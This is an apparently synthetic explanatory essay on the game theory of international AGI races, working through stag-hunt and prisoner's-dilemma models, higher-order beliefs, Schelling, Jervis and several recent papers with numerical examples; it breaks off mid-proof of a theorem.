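# Racing for AGI because of what a rival is thought to believe

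## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governments may rush to build a technology because of what they expect from it, or because of what they think a rival expects from it. The difference matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the thinking tasks on which economies and armed forces depend. Suppose that two governments each doubt that AGI is near but suspect that the other is confident it is. Each starts a crash programme to avoid coming second. Each then takes the other's programme as confirmation of its suspicion, and both end up racing for something that neither expected soon. Whether and how this could happen is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

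### A prize that may not exist

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has a separate definition from each contributor, but most include human-level performance or better across a general range of valuable tasks, with some autonomy. States could race for AGI without agreeing on a definition, because the race would be driven by the decisive prize, a lasting advantage over rivals that some people expect the first state with AGI to gain.

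The argument that AGI is a prize worth racing for depends on AI helping to build better AI. If each generation speeds up the next, a small lead could become a very large one, and AGI could soon be followed by superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Rendall and colleagues list the military uses that analysts worry about: finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defence that nothing gets past. Either would make a rival's nuclear deterrent useless.

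James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND volume, doubts all of this. He argues that a state could never test such a first strike under real conditions, and that the defender has decoys, randomised movements and other ways of delivering a weapon. Other sceptics expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, or point out that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. These objections concern what AGI would do, not when it will arrive. A government can doubt either or both, and any such doubt weakens the case for a crash programme.

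The dispute does not have to end before it can do harm. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever the technical facts. A disarming strike may be a fantasy, and the fear that a rival is close to it could still provoke preventive action. Sarah Kreps places the main danger in the long ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states must guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. (Miles Brundage disagrees with her about the remedy: she thinks a faster and more open race might steady matters, while he regards the speed as the danger.)

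Governments can already use public material to guess what a rival believes. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A Chinese official who reads the commission's report has to decide how far it reflects what the American government believes. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

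### Wanting, fearing, and fearing the fearful

A government may race to build AGI because it wants the prize, because it fears a rival that wants the prize, or because it fears a rival that is only afraid. These motives look alike from outside, since a government with any of them will build data centres and fund the work.

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace the distinction between greed and fear to Thucydides and Hobbes. In their reading of Thucydides, neither Athens nor Sparta wanted the Peloponnesian War, but each became convinced that war was coming and wanted the advantage of moving first. Diplomats from Corcyra persuaded the Athenians by telling them that Sparta, out of fear of Athens, was already preparing. This is a pure case of fearing a rival because it is afraid, since the envoys attributed no ambition to Sparta.

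A government's motive for racing determines what could stop the race. A rival's promise of restraint might be enough for a government racing out of fear, if that government believed it, but it would not stop one that wants AGI for its own sake.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In an invented case, country A's scientific advisers tell its cabinet that AGI has about one chance in twenty of arriving within ten years, and the cabinet accepts the figure. This is a first-order belief, which is what a government itself thinks about AGI and its prize. A's intelligence service then reports that the leader of country B has ordered an enormous quantity of chips and likes spending time with AI enthusiasts, and the cabinet concludes that B probably expects a decisive prize. A's belief about what B believes is second-order. One minister then remembers that A's president promised in a campaign speech to win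 the AI race. Nobody in A's cabinet took the speech seriously, but B's analysts may have. A's belief about what B thinks A believes is third-order, and further orders follow the same pattern. Beliefs of the second order and above are called higher-order.

Now suppose that the chips turn out to be for weather forecasting, and A becomes certain that B doubts AGI as much as A does. The speech is still on record, so B may think A is an enthusiast and start a programme in self-defence. A may foresee this and want a programme of its own, even though neither is mistaken about the technology. So A can know exactly what B thinks of AGI and still be unsure what B will do.

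Game theorists call uncertainty about what the other side will do strategic uncertainty, and distinguish it from uncertainty about the technology. Good spies on both sides would not necessarily remove it. If governments A and B each secretly learn that the other is doubtful, then both know that both are doubtful. But A does not know that B has found out about A, so A must still allow for the possibility that B is frightened. Removing that worry would require their doubts to be common knowledge, meaning that both know of them, both know that both know, and so on without end. A public event that each side sees the other watching can come close to creating common knowledge, which a stolen document cannot do.

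### The terms of the game

In a simplified version of the choice, a government can either race, by starting a crash programme, or hold, by keeping to the ordinary pace. Its *best response* is the action that serves it best given what it expects the other government to do. A *dominant strategy* is an action that is the best response to everything the rival might do. A "believer" here is a government for which racing is dominant because of the prize it expects. A "sceptic" thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and would hold if it were sure that the rival would hold. An *equilibrium* is a pair of actions, each a best response to the other, so that neither government gains by switching alone.

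Two believers will both race, whatever each thinks of the other. For two sceptics, a better model is the stag hunt, which the political scientist Jervis (1978) takes from Rousseau in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers stag but will chase rabbits if he expects the others to. A game in which each side prefers to hold if the other holds and to race if the other races is a *coordination game*. It has two equilibria, one where both hold and one where both race, and both players prefer the first.

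In the stag hunt, a hunter's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. This is not so in a single play of the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Jervis lists some reasons why a hunter might doubt his companions: one of them may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit, or may distrust somebody else in the party. Voicing any of these doubts makes matters worse, because it gives the others reason to expect the speaker to leave.

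Governments also sometimes overlook the good equilibrium. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build) and recommended building, but did not consider the case in which neither built.

### Schelling's burglar

The fear of a rival's fear entered strategic theory through the problem of nuclear surprise attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) set out to model whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reprinted as Schelling (1980). The paper begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for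 the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder thinks the burglar wants to.

One could try to add the fears up. Let P₁ be the chance that the other man really prefers to shoot, P₂ the chance that he thinks I do, P₃ the chance that he thinks I think he does, and so on. The overall chance that he shoots would then be

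1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Five terms of 10 per cent each would already give 41 per cent, which looks like the spiral. Schelling rejected the formula because each term is a separate guess, the early terms don't determine the later ones, and the series stops wherever the player runs out of patience.

His next model gives each side one basic risk, the chance that it attacks even when it should not. It might do so because it is irrational, makes a mistake, or "really" prefers to attack (in the AGI case, because it is a believer). Both sides know both risks. Peace is worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Suppose the other side chooses to wait. If each side's basic risk is 20 per cent, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. A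 side switches to attacking when the other's basic risk reaches 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. Here that threshold is one half.

Schelling did not find the expected multiplication of fears. Attack is certain if either player's basic risk is above the limit, because that risk alone is enough to make one side strike. When both risks are below the limit, both players can see this and have no further reason to be afraid, so fears about fears add nothing to the basic risks.

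That result is a serious challenge to the view that two sceptical governments could talk themselves into a race, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that both sides can plainly see the risks, so neither has to guess what the other is guessing. The second is that players who both see peace as the best outcome will trust each other to choose it, which assumes the stag hunt is already solved. Schelling himself thought the second assumption questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

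Schelling also found conditions under which the spiral returns. If the householder is nervous, so that fright alone makes him more likely to fire, each man's fear increases the other's. A government that decides by vote can behave similarly even if every member is rational, because members have different thresholds and a rising threat exceeds more of them. The case he worked out most fully is an imperfect warning system. Radar operators can mistake a bomber for a seagull or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. A side that fears attack will tolerate more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, who adjusts in the same direction, and both end up with a higher risk of war than either wanted. Schelling concluded that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to the other's warning system.

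An intelligence service watching for a crash AI programme faces the same trade-off between missing a real one and reporting one that does not exist. The analogy is imperfect because the service would have months or years to decide, rather than the minutes a bomber allows.

### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis described a slower spiral, the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw an offensive weapon. Jervis observes that they tended to overlook how vulnerable German trade and colonies had always been to the Royal Navy. In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), quoted in NonZero Newsletter,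 he wrote that states seeking the means of defence "get too much and too little", too much because they can now attack, and too little because others arm in response.

For Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends above all on how badly a state would be hurt if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and respond later. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead and its advocates did not. With AGI, it is disputed whether a side that fell behind could catch up. If it could, a side that doubts its rival is racing loses little by waiting for clear evidence. If the first to arrive keeps its advantage for good, a side that waits may never catch up, so even a small chance that its rival is racing matters.

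Jervis writes that the dilemma is much stronger when leaders don't see that their own arms may alarm others, and that others may arm because they are alarmed. A government that assumes its rival knows it is peaceful will read any counter-measure as proof of aggression, because it thinks an innocent rival would have nothing to fear. In 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that a nation that felt threatened by the North Atlantic treaty should recall the biblical saying about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them.

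In the AGI case, the corresponding error is third-order. Government A, a sceptic, assumes that B knows A is a sceptic. When B accelerates, A therefore rules out fear as the reason and concludes that B must be a believer. If B is actually a sceptic acting out of fear, A mistakes B's programme for evidence of belief.

Judging a rival charitably is also risky, because a government that assumes every racing rival is only frightened will eventually misjudge one that is racing out of conviction. Jervis thinks that British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War, and that this helped to destroy Europe.

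A spiral can also occur without anyone making a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Van Evera complains that Jervis's 1976 book never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and he separates tragedies from blunders. In a tragedy, each state knows that its measures threaten the other and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. In a blunder, a state misjudges the other's interests or how the other will react to a threat. A race between sceptics could be either. If A puts the chance that B is a believer at 30 per cent when the evidence it could have gathered supports only 5, better intelligence or frank discussion might end the race. But 30 per cent may be a fair reading of the evidence even though B is a sceptic. In that case A has made no identifiable error, and B may be in the same position with respect to A.

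Talking may not solve the problem in either case, because a believer who hopes to win unopposed has good reason to claim to be a sceptic. For two sceptics to race, what must be true of the payoffs, of what each government knows about the other, and of what they can credibly tell each other?

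## When a rival's beliefs change what a government should do

Some governments should ignore what a rival believes. A believer will race whatever its rival does, while some other governments will always hold, perhaps because they think AGI is impossible or are terrified of it. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, call these players "dominant strategy hawks" and "dominant strategy doves". Only the moderates between them have to predict the rival's action before choosing their own.

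Some moderates, whom Baliga and Sjöström call coordination types, want to match their opponent, as in the stag hunt. Others, the opportunists, want to do the opposite, as in the game of chicken. Suppose two countries claim the same territory. If only one sends soldiers, it gains control easily, but if both do, they may end up at war, so each wants to send soldiers only if the other doesn't. News that a rival believes in AGI therefore makes a coordination type more inclined to race and an opportunist more inclined to hold.

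### One model, two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simple model to show when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops below one half, to x.

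Acceleration by either country also exposes both to catastrophe, which might mean an AGI that nobody controls, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers. Call the cost of this K. (The RAND authors write c, but c below stands for the price of a crash programme.) The first country can then expect these payoffs:

| | Other country: baseline | Other country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
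| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − K |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − x)A + xB − K | 0.5A + 0.5B − K |

If the other country accelerates, the danger exists whether or not the government does the same, so K drops out of the comparison. Accelerating then brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive as long as coming first is worth more than coming second. If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings the same gain but also creates the danger, so the net gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − K.

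If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than K, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate regardless of what the other believes, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If K is larger, the game is a stag hunt, and each country needs to know what the other will do.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, so that accelerating gains 20. With K at 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 70, against 60 from mutual restraint, so it accelerates. With K at 50 it would get only 30, so it should hold unless it puts the chance of the other accelerating above 1 − 20/50, or 60 per cent. This is Schelling's threshold of 1 − h, with h now the gain from accelerating divided by the loss from catastrophe. If K is 25, the threshold is only 20 per cent. A coordination game with K only slightly above 20 is therefore not much safer than a prisoner's dilemma, since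 a modest suspicion is enough to make a country accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND assume that both countries have complete information about the payoffs, that they share the same view of AGI's benefits and risks, and that AGI will certainly arrive. Under these assumptions, neither country is a sceptic and neither can misread the other, so the model cannot include two sceptics who misread each other. Abraham and colleagues say later work could relax all three assumptions.

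### How far catastrophe restrains a race

In the RAND model only the fear of catastrophe can make restraint stable. A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reduces the required fear to one fraction. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and r the chance that it escapes. If nobody builds, nothing happens. A side that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − r and loses D with probability r, so building alone beats mutual restraint only if

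(1 − r)W > rD, or r < W/(W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The race is a stag hunt above that threshold. The essay is a response to a claim that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well over 50 per cent, which would require catastrophe to be no worse than winning is good.

The loss from coming second does not appear in this fraction, so the author correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does lower the level of suspicion at which a side should build. Suppose r is 20 per cent, W is 1 and D is 9, and each side would have an even chance of winning if both built. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold off until it puts the chance of the other building above 56 per cent. That threshold falls to 20 per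 cent if losing is nine times as bad as winning is good.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue that governments face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be deadly to its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who commanded it could probably ignore the courts and the legislature at home. So both governments should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and each should build it only if it expects the other to.

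Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above eight ninths, or about 89 per cent. This high threshold helps to explain why they think verification of a treaty need not be close to perfect.

They also give an example with the opposite result, in which the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards defeat by China as no better than extinction, so it builds, and would do so whenever it put the chance of China building above 10 per cent. This example leaves out war and domestic upheaval, which are among the dangers that Katzke and Futerman think make racing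 unattractive. The level of suspicion at which a government would build can evidently be almost anything, depending on how it ranks the bad outcomes.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when trust between rival states matters. In its model, each state chooses between racing to superintelligence and pausing under a moratorium. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and the harm from catastrophe is measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that both race whatever the other does if the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, and both pause whatever the other does if it is more than about 8.9 times. Between these thresholds they are in a stag hunt,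 where each does best to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. When one state is well ahead, under some conditions the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But in their model the cost is an objective quantity, the same for both states. They expect it to matter whether states hold different beliefs about the cost and what each can learn about the other's beliefs, though they leave both questions to later work.

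David Tan, a finance scholar, argues that the size of the catastrophe restrains nobody once a race is under way. In the model that Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out, one player deploys AGI worth V at a cost of I, and it works safely with probability π. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Between these two values is what Tan calls the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect a net loss. If I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 50, the region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 25. Doubling D raises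 the upper end to 37.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race in this model if each player thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, because each then wants to reach AGI first to prevent the rival's accident. Suppose a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.7. With the same I as before, the player now prefers to lead when V exceeds 6.25 if D is 50, and at any positive V if D is 100.

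The same cancellation occurs in the RAND table whenever the other country accelerates, so this result contradicts the stag-hunt argument less than it appears to. Tan says the difference arises because Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration as given. In his model, waiting achieves nothing because the rival goes ahead with the same chance of disaster. That may describe a believer fairly, but not a rival that is racing only out of fear. So a government has to judge why its rival is racing before it can tell whether Tan's model applies.

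In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing (keeping capabilities roughly in step with safety research) are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

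The size of the danger matters when a player can expect its rival to respond. For that, the players must be able to observe each other's progress. If a firm can hide its progress for some time before deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Even in this model, the danger alone does not determine the outcome for a range of risks, because the outcome also depends on what each player expects of the other.

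### When a rival's race is a reason to hold back

All of this assumes that racing becomes more attractive to one side when the other races. Game theorists call such actions *strategic complements*. If racing instead becomes less attractive when the other side races, they call the actions *strategic substitutes*. Both are plausible for AGI.

A government that expects to lose may see little point in competing. Fudenberg and Koh cite older economic models of research races in which a firm that observes its rival's progress becomes discouraged when it falls behind. A government far behind in chips and talent might reason the same way. If a crash programme would cost 2 and reduce its expected losses from 5 to 4, it should not fund the programme, however sure it is that the rival is racing. But in the moratorium model, the laggard sometimes races because the front-runner's caution gives it a chance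 to catch up.

A government may also hold back because it can copy the winner cheaply. Abraham and colleagues list this second-mover advantage among the factors their model omits. In their formula, if B, the payoff from adopting AGI second, is as large as A, then accelerating gains nothing even against an accelerating rival, so no belief about the rival can justify it. They also mention some evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models. A country focused on spreading AI could be content to let someone else pay to develop AGI.

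*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a bargaining model to show when aggression by one side gives the other more reason to be aggressive (strategic complements) and when it gives the other less (strategic substitutes). Aggressive moves are complements when the losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large, and substitutes otherwise. A government that sees AGI as a decisive prize believes the first-mover advantage is large. A government that expects spies to carry the secrets of AGI abroad within months should expect a smaller advantage, and so has much less reason to answer a rival's crash programme with its own.

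Under strategic substitutes, the spiral between two sceptics cannot start, because A becomes less inclined to race if it suspects that B is a believer. B then has a reason to look more convinced about AGI than it is, since this keeps A out of the race. Under strategic complements, B would do better to look doubtful. Anyone interpreting B's public statements therefore needs to know which kind of game B thinks it is playing.

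### What a sceptic stands to gain and lose

The RAND payoffs cannot describe two sceptics, because AGI always arrives and acceleration has no cost except the added danger. A simpler table can allow for doubt about the technology and charge for the attempt. Let q be a government's own probability that a crash programme would yield the decisive prize. W is the value to it of winning the prize, L its loss if the rival wins it, and c the cost of racing. A rival's crash programme might also do some harm even if AGI never comes, and s stands for that. Two combinations of these keep the table short:

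- μ = qW, the expected value of the prize to a government that races alone
- d = qL + s, the expected damage to a government that holds while its rival races

The government's payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 0 | −d |
| **Race** | μ − c | −c |

The bottom right cell relies on the simplifying assumption that if both governments race, they stay level. Neither then gains the prize or suffers from the other's programme, and each has only spent c.

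Nothing in the table depends on what the rival thinks of AGI. The government uses its own q to estimate both the benefit of its programme and the damage from the rival's, because the rival's confidence doesn't affect whether the technology works. The rival's beliefs affect the government's choice only by changing how likely the rival is to race.

Call that likelihood p. Racing is worth (1 − p)μ − c on average, since the government gains μ only if the rival holds, and pays c in any case. Holding is worth −pd. Racing is therefore better if

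(1 − p)μ − c > −pd, or p(d − μ) > c − μ.

If d is larger than μ, this means that the government should race when p exceeds the *race threshold*

p* = (c − μ)/(d − μ).

The threshold lies between 0 and 1 when c lies between μ and d. If μ is the smaller of the two, racing costs more than it is worth against a rival that holds but less than the damage from letting a rival race alone, and the government is a sceptic in a coordination game. If d is smaller, the government is an opportunist, which races only if its rival holds. A government for which c is smaller than both μ and d is a believer and races whatever its rival does, while one for which c is larger than both always holds.

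A coordination zone can exist only if d exceeds μ, which means that qL + s must exceed qW. Either the rival's victory must hurt the government more than the government's own victory would benefit it, or the other harms from the rival's programme must make up the difference. The first is plausible for a country fairly content with its position, which would gain something from dominating the world but would lose its independence if another country did. A country with great ambitions and little to lose might gain more from its own victory than it would lose from a rival's.

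Suppose that W is 50, L is 200, s is 1 and c is 2, in whatever units a finance ministry prefers, and that the government gives a crash programme a 2 per cent chance of yielding the prize. Then μ is 1 and d is 5, so that

p* = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 25 per cent.

This government thinks a crash programme has only a 2 per cent chance of delivering the prize. It would lose 1 by racing alone, and would much rather that nobody raced. It should still start a programme if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that its rival will.

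With the same stakes, small changes in q have large effects:

| q | μ | d | Race threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 2 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 3 | 60% |
| 2% | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| 3% | 1.5 | 7 | 9% |
| 4% | 2 | 9 | 0% |

The government holds if it puts the chance of the prize below 0.5 per cent, even if it is certain that the rival will race. Once its estimate is above 4 per cent, it races even if it is certain that the rival will hold. It can therefore count as a believer while still thinking the prize very unlikely, because whether it races depends on the stakes as well as the odds.

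These figures depend on the invented stakes and on the assumption that two racers keep level. If L were 50 instead of 200, d at a q of 2 per cent would be exactly 2, the same as the cost of racing against a racing rival. The government would then be indifferent between racing and holding back only if it were certain that the rival was racing. If two racers instead each had an even chance of winning, provided the technology works, racing against a racing rival would cost 3.5 rather than 2, because the government might lose anyway. The threshold would rise from 25 to 40 per cent, so the government could tolerate more suspicion, though a coordination zone would remain.

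The chance p that the rival races can be higher than the chance that it is a believer, because a rival sceptic may race too if it suspects that this government will. If only believers raced, a government that put the chance of facing a believer at 20 per cent would hold in the main example, and one that put it at 30 per cent would race. We still need to work out how far a sceptic's suspicion can raise p above the chance that the rival is a believer.

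### Low belief and no belief

If q is zero, the government is certain that no crash programme, its own or its rival's, can yield the prize. Then μ is 0, d equals s, and the race threshold is c/s. If s is less than c, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so no belief about the rival can justify racing. If s is 1 and c is 2, a government that is certain its rival will race loses 1 by doing nothing and 2 by racing too.

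Such a government should be pleased if its rival fervently believes in AGI, because the rival cannot spend the same money on both an impossible machine and ships or schools. If this weakens the rival enough, s is negative, and the government would like the rival's programme to be bigger.

Any reason such a government has to race must come from s. Even if a rival's enormous AI programme fails to produce AGI, it could still give the rival better cyberweapons, drones or intelligence analysis. It would also leave behind data centres and power stations that could run existing AI. While building them, the rival might have bought chips and hired engineers that others needed.

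Prestige could matter as well. Third countries that think AGI is coming may side with whoever seems to be ahead, so a government that seems to be behind could lose their support even if it doesn't share their belief. Abraham and colleagues count influence over technical standards and access to new markets among the advantages of being first to AGI, and a country with a conspicuous programme might gain some of both without ever reaching AGI.

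A second version of the RAND model comes closest to s. The two countries invest in repeated rounds, any of which may bring AGI, and until it arrives they collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. When AGI is very unlikely in any one round, a country's best choice depends almost entirely on these returns. The payoffs then imply that a country should answer an accelerating rival only if it earns more in the meantime by accelerating too than by keeping to the baseline, which in the terms used above means that s must be greater than c.

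Only harm that a crash programme would prevent belongs in s. Suppose the rival's programme would produce cyberweapons that do the government 5 units of harm, but better network defences costing 1 would stop them. The government should buy the defences, so the cyberweapons add only 1 to s. Many by-products probably have a remedy that costs less than matching the whole programme. So for a government that is certain AGI is impossible, s seems more likely to be below c than above it, although a government that cared greatly about prestige might be an exception. If s did exceed c, two such governments could still be in a coordination game, but they would be racing for cyberweapons or status rather than AGI.

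A government that gives AGI a very small chance may need to act quite differently from one that gives it none. In the main example, the rival's behaviour starts to matter once q passes 0.5 per cent. If L were 2,000 instead of 200, it would start to matter at 0.05 per cent, or one chance in 2,000. No group of advisers can reliably tell one chance in 2,000 from zero. If a minister thinks that AGI is "almost certainly" impossible but that losing would be ruinous, the country may still be in a coordination game. This could be a reason to distrust the method, since multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss can justify nearly any programme. A cabinet could reasonably refuse to spend money on that basis.

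A government with a low q gives little weight to the danger that AGI will escape control, just as it gives little weight to the prize, because it doubts that AGI will arrive at all. The danger therefore restrains it less. Suppose that AGI, if it comes, has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 500. With q at 2 per cent, the expected loss is 1, and both governments bear it if either races. Adding this loss to the main example raises the race threshold from 25 to 40 per cent, which makes a race less likely, but a race is still possible.

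At a q of 50 per cent, the expected loss from catastrophe is 25, the same as the expected value of the prize. This government would be a believer if there were no risk of catastrophe. Given the risk, it would hold if it were sure its rival would too, but a slight doubt would be enough to make it race, because its race threshold is only 2 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes, expected something like this in 2024. He argued that if Washington and Beijing both took AGI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see what the winner stood to gain, and that any agreement between them would be very unstable.

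The main restraint on a sceptical government, then, is the cost of a crash programme, which can change. If c in the main example falls from 2 to 1.2, with q still at 2 per cent and no allowance for catastrophe, the race threshold drops from 25 to 5 per cent. The government will now race on a much weaker suspicion of its rival, even though it is no more hopeful about AGI.

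## How a small chance of facing a believer can make everyone race

A sceptic that puts the chance of facing a believer at 5 per cent should put the chance that its rival races higher than that. Some sceptics almost want a programme already, so a 5 per cent risk of facing a racing rival is enough to make them start one. Their racing raises the risk above 5 per cent, which leads some slightly more reluctant sceptics to race, and that raises the risk again. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, work out when this process stops early and when it continues until every possible government races.

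Schelling's basic model produced no such spiral because all its ordinary players have the same threshold, so none is close enough to racing for a small risk to push it into doing so. Baliga and Sjöström include governments with every degree of readiness to race.

### The set-up

The payoffs are the same as in the previous section's table. Both governments know μ (the expected value of racing alone) and d (the expected damage from holding while the rival races), which are the same for each. The cost c differs, and each government knows only its own. It knows its rival's cost only as a distribution F, where F(c) is the probability that the cost is c or less. The two costs are independent, so a government learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own. Both choose at the same time.

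Costs range from zero to a maximum below d, so every possible government would race if it were sure its rival was racing.

A rival may be unable to estimate the cost of a weapons programme because it depends on what the leader gives up. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this varies with how much he cares about other goals, such as reducing poverty. They add that the private information could equally be about a benefit. If a crash programme costs everyone 4 and a government privately expects it to bring benefits worth b, its net cost is 4 − b. This is near zero for a government that expects a great deal from AGI and 4 for one that expects nothing. If c is read as this net cost, a lower c means a stronger belief in AGI's benefits.

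Rearranging the race threshold of the previous section gives a cut-off for costs. With p again the probability that the rival races, a government races if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

If the rival is sure to hold, the cut-off is μ, and only believers race. As p rises, the cut-off moves up towards d.

### Nine steps to a certain race

Suppose that net costs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, that d is 5 and that μ is 0.2. Believers are the governments with a net cost below 0.2, which is 5 per cent of the range. If only they raced, p would be 5 per cent and the cut-off would be 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.44. But 11 per cent of possible governments have a net cost below 0.44. Putting 11 per cent back into the rule gives a cut-off of 0.73, and the process continues:

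| Step | Cut-off | Share of possible governments that race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.07 | 27% |
| 5 | 1.49 | 37% |
| 6 | 1.99 | 50% |
| 7 | 2.58 | 65% |
| 8 | 3.30 | 82% |
| 9 | above 4 | 100% |

For each percentage point added to the chance that the rival races, another 1.2 per cent of possible governments choose to race. Because 1.2 is greater than one, each increase leads to a larger one.

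A government with a net cost of 3.5 holds out until the last step, but it still races, even though it would lose 3.3 by racing alone and thinks there is only one chance in twenty that its rival is a believer. If the rival is an identical government that reasons the same way, each ends up with −3.5 when both could have had 0, although neither is mistaken about the other. Two governments drawn from this range are both sceptics 90 per cent of the time, and they race in every one of those cases.

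### Theorem 1

Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for a complete spread the *multiplier condition*:

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

Suppose every government with a cost below c races. A government with cost c meets one of these with probability F(c), so it loses F(c)d on average by holding back. If that loss is at least c, racing is no worse than holding back even without the chance of getting μ, and that chance makes racing strictly better, so this government races too. If F(c)d is at least c at every cost, racing spreads to every government.

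By Theorem 1, if the multiplier condition holds, then for any μ above zero, however small, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and in it every government races. If the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments hold.

The proof of the first part is short. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the spread stopped at some cost c* below the maximum. A government with exactly that cost would have to be indifferent, so

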